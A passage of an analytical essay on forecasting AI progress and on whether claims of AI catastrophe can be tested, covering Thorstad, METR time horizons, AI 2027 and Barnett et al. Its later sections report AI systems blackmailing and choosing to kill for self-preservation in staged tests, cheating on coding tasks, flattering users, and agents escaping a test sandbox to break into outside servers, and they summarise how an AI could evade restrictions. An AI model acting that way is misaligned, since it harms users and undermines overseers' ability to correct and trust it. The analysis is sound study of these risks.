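On the website of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci takes Chalmers's phrase "absent defeaters" to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". If that were right, Chalmers would be saying only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which nobody could deny.

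Chalmers's definition is narrower. A defeater is something that stops intelligent systems from creating other intelligent systems when they have the ability to do so. A nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest could do this. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they would mean that the machines lacked the ability. If returns diminish quickly enough, the third premise is false.

Chalmers says in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count either as a circumstance that stops a system from using its ability or as a sign that it never had the ability. If AI+ arrived and progress then stopped for lack of chips, a critic could say that this refuted the third premise, and a defender could reply that the premise only described what would happen without a shortage. They should settle which shortages would count against the premise before one happens.

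Even with a clear definition, the clause doesn't make the defeaters unlikely. Suppose we are 90% confident that there will be AI++ if no defeater occurs, and we think each of the three steps has a 0.7 chance of avoiding defeaters, given that the earlier steps did. The probability of reaching AI++ by this route is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.31

A reader can accept the conditional argument and still expect no superintelligence. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines choose not to take the next step. He says it is "far from obvious" that there will be any defeaters, and concludes only that we should take the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion very seriously. That conclusion is reasonable, since nobody has shown the defeaters to be either likely or unlikely, but it doesn't make an explosion the default forecast.

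### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

David Thorstad thinks the forecast of an intelligence explosion is the one that makes a special assumption. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he points out that an explosion requires growth to accelerate and to keep accelerating until machines are far more intelligent than people. He gives this claim a low prior probability, so he thinks it needs strong evidence. For him, it isn't enough that such growth is physically possible or that our evidence fails to rule it out.

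Growth can accelerate for a long time and then slow down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The model needed few assumptions, but one of them was that birth rates would not fall as people became richer and better educated.

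Thorstad's other reasons concern what might slow AI down. Good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort. A single slow component can also hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the whole computation is only ten times faster. Physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the heat that a chip can survive, are another obstacle.

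He also doubts that intelligence improves as fast as hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance.

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is one comparison, between Alan Turing and an average person. Turing helped design the computer and most people designed nothing comparable, so Chalmers infers that small differences in ability produce large differences in what people design. But Turing worked when the field was new and the easy discoveries were still available. Many of his contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than him and much worse at designing computers. The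 objection is convincing, because one example from the start of a field can't show that returns will stay high for dozens of generations.

### Answers to Thorstad

It doesn't follow from ideas becoming harder to find that progress will slow. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of their efficiency also doubles the amount of research they can do. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it takes

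1.5 / 2 = 0.75

times as long. Progress then speeds up even though every step is harder than the last. If each doubling needs three times as much research as the one before, it takes 1.5 times as long and progress slows. The rate stays constant only if each doubling needs exactly twice as much.

Economists express the same condition with elasticities, which give the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. In Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues' model (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026), progress accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms increases the rate of new improvements by more than 1%, with human labor, computing power and other outside inputs held fixed. If the increase is less than 1%, growth slows. If it is exactly 1%, growth continues at a constant rate, a case they call a "knife-edge".

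With fixed inputs, steady growth requires an exact coincidence, which is a problem for the view that steady growth is the natural default. AI has been able to improve fairly steadily without that coincidence because companies keep adding researchers and chips. A forecast that present growth will continue therefore also assumes that companies will keep adding them.

Is the loop strong enough to accelerate? Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have been tripling each year, which gives a return to research of 1. They also estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by about 6.5% on a suitable scale. For the loop to accelerate by itself, a one-point rise in the index must therefore make AI research more productive by at least

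1 / 6.5 ≈ 15%

Engineers' reports suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents came into use. That gives the loop a strength of 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, which is below the required threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues stress that this estimate is rough and say the 9% has been increasing. On this evidence Thorstad is right about the present, but the conclusion would reverse if the 9% grew by about another two-thirds.

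Bottlenecks could prevent an intelligence explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how easily more research labor can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. If it can't do so well enough, an explosion driven by software alone requires returns to research so high that human researchers could have caused one without AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds a similar limit in its model, where research capacity eventually grows at the slower of two rates, one set by how fast effective computing power grows and the other by how fast AI takes over tasks that only humans could do before.

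Researchers haven't settled how high the returns are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a detailed study of software research by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which found that returns might be high enough for growth to accelerate, but that the evidence was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues say that attempts to measure how well labor can replace computing power have also been inconclusive.

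Some forecasts of very rapid change don't need this loop. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade even if AI doesn't improve itself, computing power stops growing soon and algorithms improve more slowly. Their forecast avoids several of Thorstad's objections, but it still assumes that AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. According to the abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but self-improvement could credibly change AI's abilities quickly enough to affect safety.

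Skeptics can overstate their case too. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) says that rising costs and shrinking gains refute the mechanism behind the explosion. Annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores can't exceed 100%, so a system that already answers nine questions in ten correctly can gain at most 10 more points, however much it improves. The rising costs are better evidence because they suggest that progress so far has depended on growing inputs, but they don't show what will happen once AI does more of the research.

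### Choosing which trend to continue

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave a horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The growth rate in the same data depends on where the trend starts, and the last column of the table shows what the 320 minutes would become after two years at each rate.

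| Start of trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold | about 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | about 250 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | about 1,600 hours |

Someone who says they are simply continuing the trend could mean 70 hours, which is less than two working weeks, or 1,600 hours, which is most of a working year.

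Fitting the trend from 2019 uses more data and doesn't require progress to have changed speed, whereas fitting it from 2024 assumes a lasting change around then. Allowing a bend in the trend makes the hypothesis more flexible, so the data have to fit much better to justify it. The research group Epoch AI provides independent support for a bend, reporting in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This supports using the faster rate for the near future, but doesn't show how long it will last.

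Newer measurements favor the faster trends but don't settle which one is right. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20%, equivalent to at most about a month of progress at the 89-day rate. METR then estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026. Starting from 320 minutes four months earlier, the 196-day trend predicts about 8 hours and the 89-day trend about 14. But METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so the newest estimate is at the limit of what those tasks can reliably measure.

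Other recent estimates fall in between. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, or six- to eightfold growth a year. The UK's AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that systems complete 80% of the time.

Each of these extrapolations assumes something about inputs. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and that the leading companies' staff grew two- or threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. A company with 3,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have 729,000 after five years. That trend will almost certainly break, so we can't assume every trend continues. A forecaster who expects the horizon to keep growing needs something to replace the missing employees, and the obvious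 candidate is AI systems that do research. Limits on electricity and money may also slow the growth in computing power.

The measurements also require assumptions. METR's tasks are tidier than much real work, and a system that succeeds half the time may still need someone to check everything it does. The philosopher Toby Ord has found signs that the cost of completing these tasks is rising faster than their length. If so, the horizon could keep growing while fewer of the longest tasks were worth giving to AI.

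Thorstad asked his opponents for a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and the time horizon, which measures task length, is now a candidate. Yet Epoch's index has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year since 2024, so whether progress looks exponential depends on the scale. Task length is probably more useful than the index for predicting whether AI will do most AI research, because research consists of tasks that people can time, though it doesn't measure everything research needs.

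Whether continuation is the default also depends on how far ahead we look. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that progress slows sharply and doesn't recover. Continued rapid progress through next year then has a probability of 0.9. The probability that it lasts all nine years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2035 is

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

On these figures, a plateau is unlikely in any particular year, as the optimist says, but so are nine uninterrupted years of progress, as the skeptic says. A forecaster who accepts the figures should therefore expect rapid progress next year and a slowdown by 2035. However, AI might do most AI research well before 2035, so A could still be true if progress slows late in the period.

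### AI 2027 and the cost of a precise story

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, turned such trends into a month-by-month story. By March 2027, an imaginary company has AI systems that outperform the best human programmers, which it uses to speed up its research. It is soon running 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking 57 times as fast as a person. The story ends either with the company racing ahead and AI killing nearly everyone, or with people slowing down in time to keep control.

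Not all the authors expected the dates in the story, and Eli Lifland's median was closer to 2031. The scenario could arrive years late without undermining the authors' main concern, that automated research could produce systems people can't control. The company and most of the plot are illustrative, but that concern depends on the claim that automation greatly speeds up research.

A blogger called titotal attacked the timing model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One version of the model makes each doubling of the time horizon take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones, however many there are, fit into a total of

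4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at one minute or one hour. Because the model makes so little use of how capable AI is today, the 10% shortening needs strong evidence. The forecast gives reasons to expect shorter doublings. Going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute ones, and a system that can do anything people can do has no natural limit on task length. These reasons make some shortening plausible, but they don't support 10% in particular.

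Critics also objected to the storytelling, because a vivid plot can make a forecast seem more likely than its assumptions justify, as the experiment with the invasion of Poland showed. But the dates and numbers also let readers check the story's accuracy, which is harder with a vague warning.

In early 2026 its authors graded their predictions for 2025. They judged that progress on their quantified measures was at about 65% of the pace in the story, and that most of their other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the AI programmers due in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028. The forecast, which many readers had dismissed, would then be off by one year. But it hadn't been confirmed, since the authors graded themselves and the events that matter most hadn't happened yet. In December 2025 the same group had published a new model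 that put full automation of coding roughly three years later than the old one did.

### What the forecasting record shows

Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In a 1996 article, Yudkowsky predicted the singularity by 2021, partly by extrapolating computer speeds. He reasoned that if machines as capable as people take two years to double computing speed, the faster machines will need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and the whole series will end after four years. He later marked the article as obsolete. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that software, not hardware, was the main bottleneck, and that human-level AI by 2040 would surprise him.

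Other forecasts underestimated progress. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt reported how professional forecasters had done at predicting AI test scores, an exercise he had arranged. The forecasters expected the best system to solve 12.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and it solved 50.3%. But they overestimated progress in making image recognition resistant to deliberate tampering. The Forecasting Research Institute said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

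In three past cases, counting the stated assumptions would not have separated the forecasts that failed from the one that succeeded. Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast could be stated in a few lines, but it relied on the unstated assumption that faster hardware was most of what AI needed. The population model of 1960 was also simple and also failed. The prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling was just as simple, but it was right for decades. Asking how likely each assumption was might have helped, but that is easy to say now that we know which ones were false.

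Preferring forecasts that nobody had refuted would have helped even less. In 1996 nobody could refute a forecast of a singularity in 2021, of one in 2050, or of none at all. After 2021 we can reject the first, but the other two remain unrefuted only because too little time has passed to test them. A rule that favors unrefuted forecasts will keep favoring later dates, without any evidence that they are more accurate.

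A handful of cases can't settle which approach is better. A method that is right half the time will be right in at least three out of four randomly chosen cases with probability 5/16, or about 0.31. We also don't choose the cases at random, because skeptics remember the failed prophecies of the 1960s and people who expect rapid progress remember the mathematics test.

Studies of many technologies avoid part of this problem. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) used historical cost data on 53 technologies. They extrapolated each technology's trend from the data available at various past dates and compared the forecasts with what happened. Costs tended to fall exponentially, at a different rate for each technology, and a simple model with random shocks accounted well for how the forecast errors grew with time.

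This gives some support to forecasts that continue past trends, provided that the forecaster widens the range of likely outcomes as the date gets further away. It supports a forecast of next year's time horizon more strongly than one for 2035. But people are more likely to keep long cost records for technologies that kept improving, which may make continuation look safer than it is. The study also followed costs, and falling costs don't show that a machine will acquire new abilities, let alone start to improve itself.

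### What would settle the dispute

Which side has the special assumption would matter much less if we could measure the strength of the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues say AI companies could publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and how much of their technical progress comes from AI. They also suggest randomized trials to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. If a one-point rise in Epoch's index reliably increased productivity by 20%, and the other estimates held, acceleration would no longer need a special assumption, while an increase that stayed near 9% would support Thorstad.

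A company could test whether computing power is a bottleneck by randomly giving some teams more AI labor and others more computing power for experiments, then comparing their progress. A simpler option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, adding millions of automated ones probably won't cause an explosion. The managers would be guessing, but it is easier to guess about their own teams next year than about the world in 2035.

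Settling the dispute over the trend will require longer tasks, since METR's present set can't reliably distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 100-hour one. Forecasters will also have to state in advance their starting date and the inputs they expect. A slowdown after chip supplies stopped growing would be a poor test of a forecast that assumed they would keep growing. There would be much stronger evidence of a plateau if progress slowed while companies were still adding chips and researchers as quickly as before.

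## Whether claims about future AI can be refuted before the event

Forecasts of faster AI progress can be checked against new measurements every few months, but a forecast that AI will kill everyone seems testable only by the event itself, which no one would survive to observe. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen raised this objection against people who warn of AI catastrophe. He called their position unscientific and asked what the testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it.

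The demand is easy to reject in that form, since nobody should run the experiment. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a demand that is harder to reject, asking people who expect a catastrophe to predict something that would happen before it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work in the economy, so they have a stake in the answer. Their paper criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares that contains the story of Sable.

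### The thesis and the charge

Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, which means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside a system so that its output scores better. In their central thesis, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives developers little control over what the system will end up wanting. They compare training to evolution, where it would have been hard to predict that humans would enjoy ice cream. They expect training to produce preferences that are just as hard to foresee and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They conclude that once systems with such preferences are more powerful than people, the systems will kill everyone as a side effect of getting what they want.

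Barnett and colleagues expect today's AI systems to show some sign that the thesis is right, because it concerns systems built by roughly the present methods. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see a hostile superintelligence. But they call a theory of those methods "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligent systems. They complain that the chapter with the main argument spends about 800 words on a dialogue between two fictional aliens and over 1,400 on an imaginary AI company, and offers almost no research. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or how easily developers would get them to act friendly, and then said that their theory had always been compatible with both.

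It is fair to require that claims about future AI be refutable before the event, as long as the early evidence doesn't have to look like a small version of the disaster. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse under 100 tons may expect no visible damage under 10, but she can still test the same steel in a laboratory. Similarly, AI researchers can already gather evidence about whether training gives systems the aims that developers intend.

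Barnett and colleagues think the comparison with evolution fails on this point. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds little information and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network, so they compare it to the way a brain learns. A child raised among people who condemn lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too. A reader of a forum copy of their essay replied that developers adjust all those connections using a crude score and a rule simple enough to fit easily into DNA. The reader has a point, because being able to change every connection doesn't help much if nobody knows which changes would produce honesty.

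Neither side consistently treats the theory as untestable. Barnett and colleagues say the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely, if ever, happens. This objection works only if the theory makes predictions about present systems. Yudkowsky and Soares list bad behavior by recent systems and say it looks just like what their theory predicts. If so, the absence of such behavior should have made them less confident. The theory therefore does predict something about present systems, and the useful question is how much.

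### The coworker's cookies

Yudkowsky and Soares say we learn little about an AI system's aims when it insists that it is friendly, because developers trained it until it said that sort of thing. Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could be generous or plotting to poison everyone. Both explanations predict the cookies, and nothing so far refutes the plot, but nobody takes it seriously because nothing supports it.

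In Bayesian terms, the cookies have a likelihood ratio of 1. If one coworker in ten million is a poisoner, the chance that this coworker is a poisoner is still one in ten million after the cookies appear. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we should believe in a hidden plot because nobody has ruled it out.

But the example relies on how much we know about coworkers. People have long shared food and have seldom poisoned each other. We have no such record for systems more capable than people, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer their argument about training in its place. A closer comparison might be a job interview, where nearly every applicant claims to be hard-working. The interviewer learns little from this because lazy applicants say it too, and has to use other evidence to estimate how many applicants are lazy.

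Good behavior could still add up. Suppose a system with dangerous aims behaves well in a given conversation with probability 0.90, and a harmless system with probability 0.99. One good conversation multiplies the odds of dangerous aims by

0.90 / 0.99 ≈ 0.91

which is almost nothing. Fifty good conversations would multiply the odds by 0.91 fifty times over and cut them more than a hundredfold, if the conversations were independent. People have had many more than fifty. To explain why this doesn't settle the matter, Yudkowsky and Soares need to say that the conversations aren't independent, because training taught the system to behave well in all of them, whatever it wants.

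That is plausible for ordinary chat but less so for situations far from anything in training, and Barnett and colleagues point out that people constantly put AI systems in such situations and give them new tools. Their evidence carries some weight here, but less against the fear of a takeover. A coworker could poison the office today, but no AI system of 2025 had a realistic chance of taking over the world, so a system that understood this would have had no reason to try.

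### Predicting the end but not the way there

Barnett had made a similar complaint the year before, in a comment on the communications strategy that MIRI published in May 2024. He wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20%. He argued that anyone with a model good enough to support such confidence should be able to make new predictions with it about the years before doom.

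MIRI had said in the post that it wasn't focusing on demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, but that it supported other people's efforts to demonstrate earlier and weaker versions. In its view, the abilities that worry it most can't really be demonstrated, and "by the time they can, it will be too late."

According to Barnett, Yudkowsky answers that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. One person in the discussion gave the example that we can say something reasonable about the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. Another replied that anyone who forecasts the climate of 2100 almost always has forecasts for 2040 and 2070 too. Likewise, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to look for it beforehand, though perhaps not its color.

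Leonardo da Vinci saw birds fly and guessed correctly that people would one day fly too, centuries before anyone knew what an airplane would look like. Birds gave him a reason to think human flight was possible, but not to predict when it would happen or to put the chance at 80% within a century.

We can sometimes predict an outcome confidently while knowing little about the path to it. If we drop a marble into a bowl, we can't say how it will roll, but we know it will end up at the bottom because we know the shape of the bowl. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise need a reason to think that nearly all paths to superintelligence lead to catastrophe. Critics can examine that reason without waiting for the outcome.

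Part of their reason is that engineers will get only one try. Before a system is powerful enough to kill us, engineers can test and correct it. Afterward it must never try, because it would succeed. So every method has to work the first time it matters, on a system unlike the ones engineers tested it on. Barnett and colleagues object that power comes in degrees. Microsoft would be hard to shut down, they say, but it can't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in the same middle range, where people can notice problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

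Gradual progress helps, because we learn more from testing a slightly weaker system than a much weaker one. It doesn't remove the problem, because at some point people will still have to rely on the first system that could defeat them. How much we learn from the last test before then depends on how big a step that system is, which was the subject of the dispute over an intelligence explosion.

An untestable claim can still be true. In 1900 nobody could check what most of the far side of the Moon looked like, but it had craters. An astronomer of the time could reasonably have expected them, because the near side has craters. Without that evidence, she would have had no grounds for being 80% sure of anything about the far side. Barnett's complaint works best as an objection to high confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

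### Whether falsifiability is symmetric

Some people reply that if the forecast of doom is untestable, so is the forecast that everything will be fine. This argument came up in the comments on the LessWrong post *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, which suggests that OpenAI publicly stake its reputation on testable claims about its ability to control AI. A commenter called 1a3orn answered that people who fear catastrophe didn't need to wait for OpenAI and could make surprising predictions themselves, about something other than human extinction.

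Another participant said they already had. About a decade earlier, they had predicted that AGI would arrive within our lifetimes, that it would be an agent and not just a tool, that one system would handle many kinds of task, and that companies and nations would race to build it and neglect safety. Others in the thread replied that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had made much the same predictions in the 1990s. 1a3orn added that some claims more specific to MIRI looked wrong, such as the claim that intelligence would come from clever algorithms rather than computing power. The defender answered that better algorithms had produced about half of the progress.

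The defender answered the critics with a cartoon of a dog in a burning room. Someone who expects the dog to die predicts that the fire will grow and the room will get hotter. These predictions can be tested against a rival who expects the fire to go out, but not against one who also expects the fire to grow but thinks the dog will somehow survive. Neither of those last two views can be tested against the other until the dog dies or survives, so the defender concluded that "falsifiability is symmetric".

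If two theories give the same probability to every observation before the final event, none of those observations can change the odds between them. The defender is right to that extent. A critic who claims to win because the defender's theory is untested is mistaken, since the critic's own theory is equally untested against the defender's.

The defender's point doesn't make the two theories equally likely. Generosity and poisoning predict the same things until somebody eats a cookie, so evidence gathered before then leaves the odds where they started, which can be very uneven. Doomers and their critics have to argue about where the odds should start, using reasons that don't depend on the untested part.

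Popper called a claim falsifiable if an observation could contradict it. A loss of control would refute the claim that people will never lose control of AI, provided that somebody could still notice. Years without such a loss can't refute an undated forecast that it will happen. The optimist's claim is therefore easier to refute, which Popper would have counted in its favor.

Quiet years do still count for something. If the pessimist's theory gives catastrophe a 5% chance each year and the rival theory gives it no chance at all, ten quiet years multiply the pessimist's odds by

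0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Years without a catastrophe make a pessimistic theory less probable but do not refute it. If a pessimist says the danger begins only with much stronger systems, the theory gives catastrophe a near-zero chance in the early years, so getting through them safely barely lowers the theory's probability. This is legitimate if the pessimist says so in advance and names the level of ability at which the danger begins. If that level rises every time AI reaches it, the theory is becoming more flexible, which lowers its probability under Bayes' rule.

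1a3orn's request is therefore reasonable despite the reply. Two theories about how AI works will rarely agree on everything up to the predicted event, and their defenders can usually find differences if they look. A forecaster who won't look for them deserves less trust than one who does, but may still be right.

### Could a mathematical model settle it?

If nobody can safely test a claim by experiment, it might be possible to evaluate it with theory. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines what a model would need to evaluate the case for extinction. It considers the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will lead to the extinction of humanity. The paper calls this a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

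The argument they examine has four steps:

1. People can't specify their values perfectly.
2. A system with an imperfect goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Extreme disruption would kill us, since we depend on our bodies and our environment.
4. Restrictions won't hold a powerful enough system. It might get people to act for it, copy itself, break the restrictions, or do something that its designers didn't foresee.

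The argument needs all four steps, but any one of the ways around the restrictions is enough for the last.

A model can be useful here without being accurate, but it must include the things the argument is about. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of someone who says a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. We can't test that claim with a model in which the Moon stands still.

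To see what this requires for AI, imagine a small simulated town in which an AI has orders to make the residents happy. The town has to meet these conditions before it can tell us anything about the argument:

- Happiness can't simply be a number stored in the program, because then the designers could specify it perfectly and the first step would never arise. It has to depend on complicated facts about the residents' lives.
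- The AI must be able to take apart nearly everything in the town. If the houses are indestructible scenery, it has no reason to disrupt them.
- The residents must be able to die out, in a way that stands for human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one way around its restrictions. The residents might react flexibly enough for it to manipulate them, or it might be able to copy itself. The restrictions might exist inside the town, as a lock that it can pick. Or the town might work in ways its designers don't know about.
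- The designers must have tried to represent the real world at least roughly. A town that somebody designed to produce a disaster proves nothing when it produces one.

A rigorous proof also requires that an outstanding team of experts be able to find the AI's near-optimal strategy and prove that it is near-optimal. The real world meets every condition except this one. The experts could perhaps do this for a town with a happiness number and unbreakable houses, but that town is useless for judging the argument, and each feature that would make it useful would also make it harder to solve.

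Kovarik and colleagues conclude that rigorous theory may be extremely difficult to develop, and that experiments may require building ever more powerful AI. Scientists might therefore be unable to determine with current methods whether the danger of extinction by AI is real.

They offer this only as a possibility. They give good reasons why each condition adds complexity, but they don't rule out a solvable model that meets them all. They also allow that researchers might split the question into parts and study each with a simpler model. And science often manages without exact solutions. Weather forecasters rely on simulations that nobody can solve on paper, and they check them against the next day's weather. Nobody could check a prediction of extinction after the event, so researchers would have to check the parts instead.

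Even a proof would not settle whether the loss-of-control scenario will happen, because the hypothesis concerns goals pursued with unlimited power. Nobody knows whether an AI system in 2035 will have anything close to that.

### What the behavior of 2025 and 2026 favors

In the online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behavior as signs that AI systems have alien drives:

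- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed and wrote computer worms.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in an imaginary situation that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT flattered its users excessively after an update.
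- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is recognizably human; Hitler, for example, was a person. They think the list supports a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives, and add that such behavior is rare.

Their own theory has the same fault they find in the book. Human behavior ranges from sharing cookies to genocide, so "AI systems will behave like people" rules out very little. For the list to support the theory, the theory would have to predict which human behavior to expect, how often and in what circumstances.

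A third explanation is what researchers call misspecified reward. Developers reward a system for something slightly different from what they want, such as passing tests instead of writing good code, and the system learns to get the reward.

Later evidence is relevant to all three. In July 2026, during an OpenAI hacking test, agents escaped their closed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

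The table shows one way to weigh all this. Each figure is a rough guess at the probability that someone would have seen the behavior by now if the explanation at the top of the column were the main cause of AI misbehavior.

| Behavior | Alien aims | Human-like faults | Misspecified rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail or killing to avoid being shut down, in staged tests | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
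| Antisemitic outbursts | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Flattering users, even in their delusions | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Leaving a test to break into outside servers | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Blackmail barely helps us choose between the explanations, because a system with almost any aim has reason to avoid being shut down, and human writing has many examples of people threatening others to save themselves. Antisemitism is easy to learn from text that people wrote, and there is no particular reason an alien mind would arrive at it. We should expect flattery if developers reward answers that users like. The break-in is harder to explain as an imitation of people, because a professional hired to test one company's system would seldom attack another's.

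Multiplying the numbers in each column gives about 0.008 for alien aims, 0.020 for human-like faults and 0.049 for misspecified rewards. On these guesses, the evidence favors misspecified rewards over alien aims by nearly 6 to 1, and over human-like faults by a bit more than 2 to 1. The order of the other two depends on one chatbot's outburst. Without the row for Grok, alien aims would score higher than human-like faults, though misspecified rewards would still score highest.

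The multiplication relies on two doubtful assumptions, that the rows are independent and that one cause explains them all. Grok's outburst probably came mostly from data, and the cheating mostly from rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares also picked their cases because the cases seemed to fit. A fair count would include the many conversations in which nothing went wrong.

The explanations also overlap. If developers reward a system for passing tests, it may come to pursue passing tests for its own sake, which no person does. Yudkowsky and Soares could call that an alien aim and say that such aims begin with misspecified rewards. But the aim is then fairly predictable from what the developers rewarded, and Yudkowsky and Soares had said that a system's preferences would be practically impossible to predict. So the evidence gives more support to their claim that developers don't get what they intend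 than to their claim that nobody can foresee what developers will get.

The loss-of-control scenario requires only the weaker claim. Assumption B is that AI systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend, which is true both of a system that aims for a high score and of one with human-like faults. One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues said that a single superintelligent human would also be dangerous, since people's preferences differ and are often selfish. Barnett and colleagues' best reply to the book, that the faults are human ones, would therefore not refute B.

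### Who predicted it beforehand

Researchers had seen systems exploit their rewards long before anyone trained a chatbot. In 1998 two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius. In 2004 others rewarded a Lego robot for staying on a track, and it learned to drive forward along a straight stretch and then reverse over it. Another reader of the same essay gave these examples to show that MIRI deserves no special credit for predicting such failures. That is relevant to whether we should trust MIRI's judgment, but a correct prediction supports the explanation equally, whoever made it.

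Predictions of self-preservation in AI predate observations of it. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources. The staged blackmail tests fit this prediction, although the testers designed the situations to see whether such behavior would occur, and a system trained on many stories about rebellious machines might be acting out a familiar role.

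Kovarik and colleagues came close to predicting flattery in 2024, when they noted that if developers keep training a system on human feedback, this amounts to maximizing human approval over the long term. They also described a robot that is ordered to stay inside a chalk circle and hacks a nearby computer to upload a copy of its code. That resembles the break-in of 2026, but they meant it as an illustration of what could happen and gave no probability or date. Describing a possibility that later comes true counts for less than predicting it, because the same writers could have described many others that didn't come true.

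### Predictions that would separate the explanations

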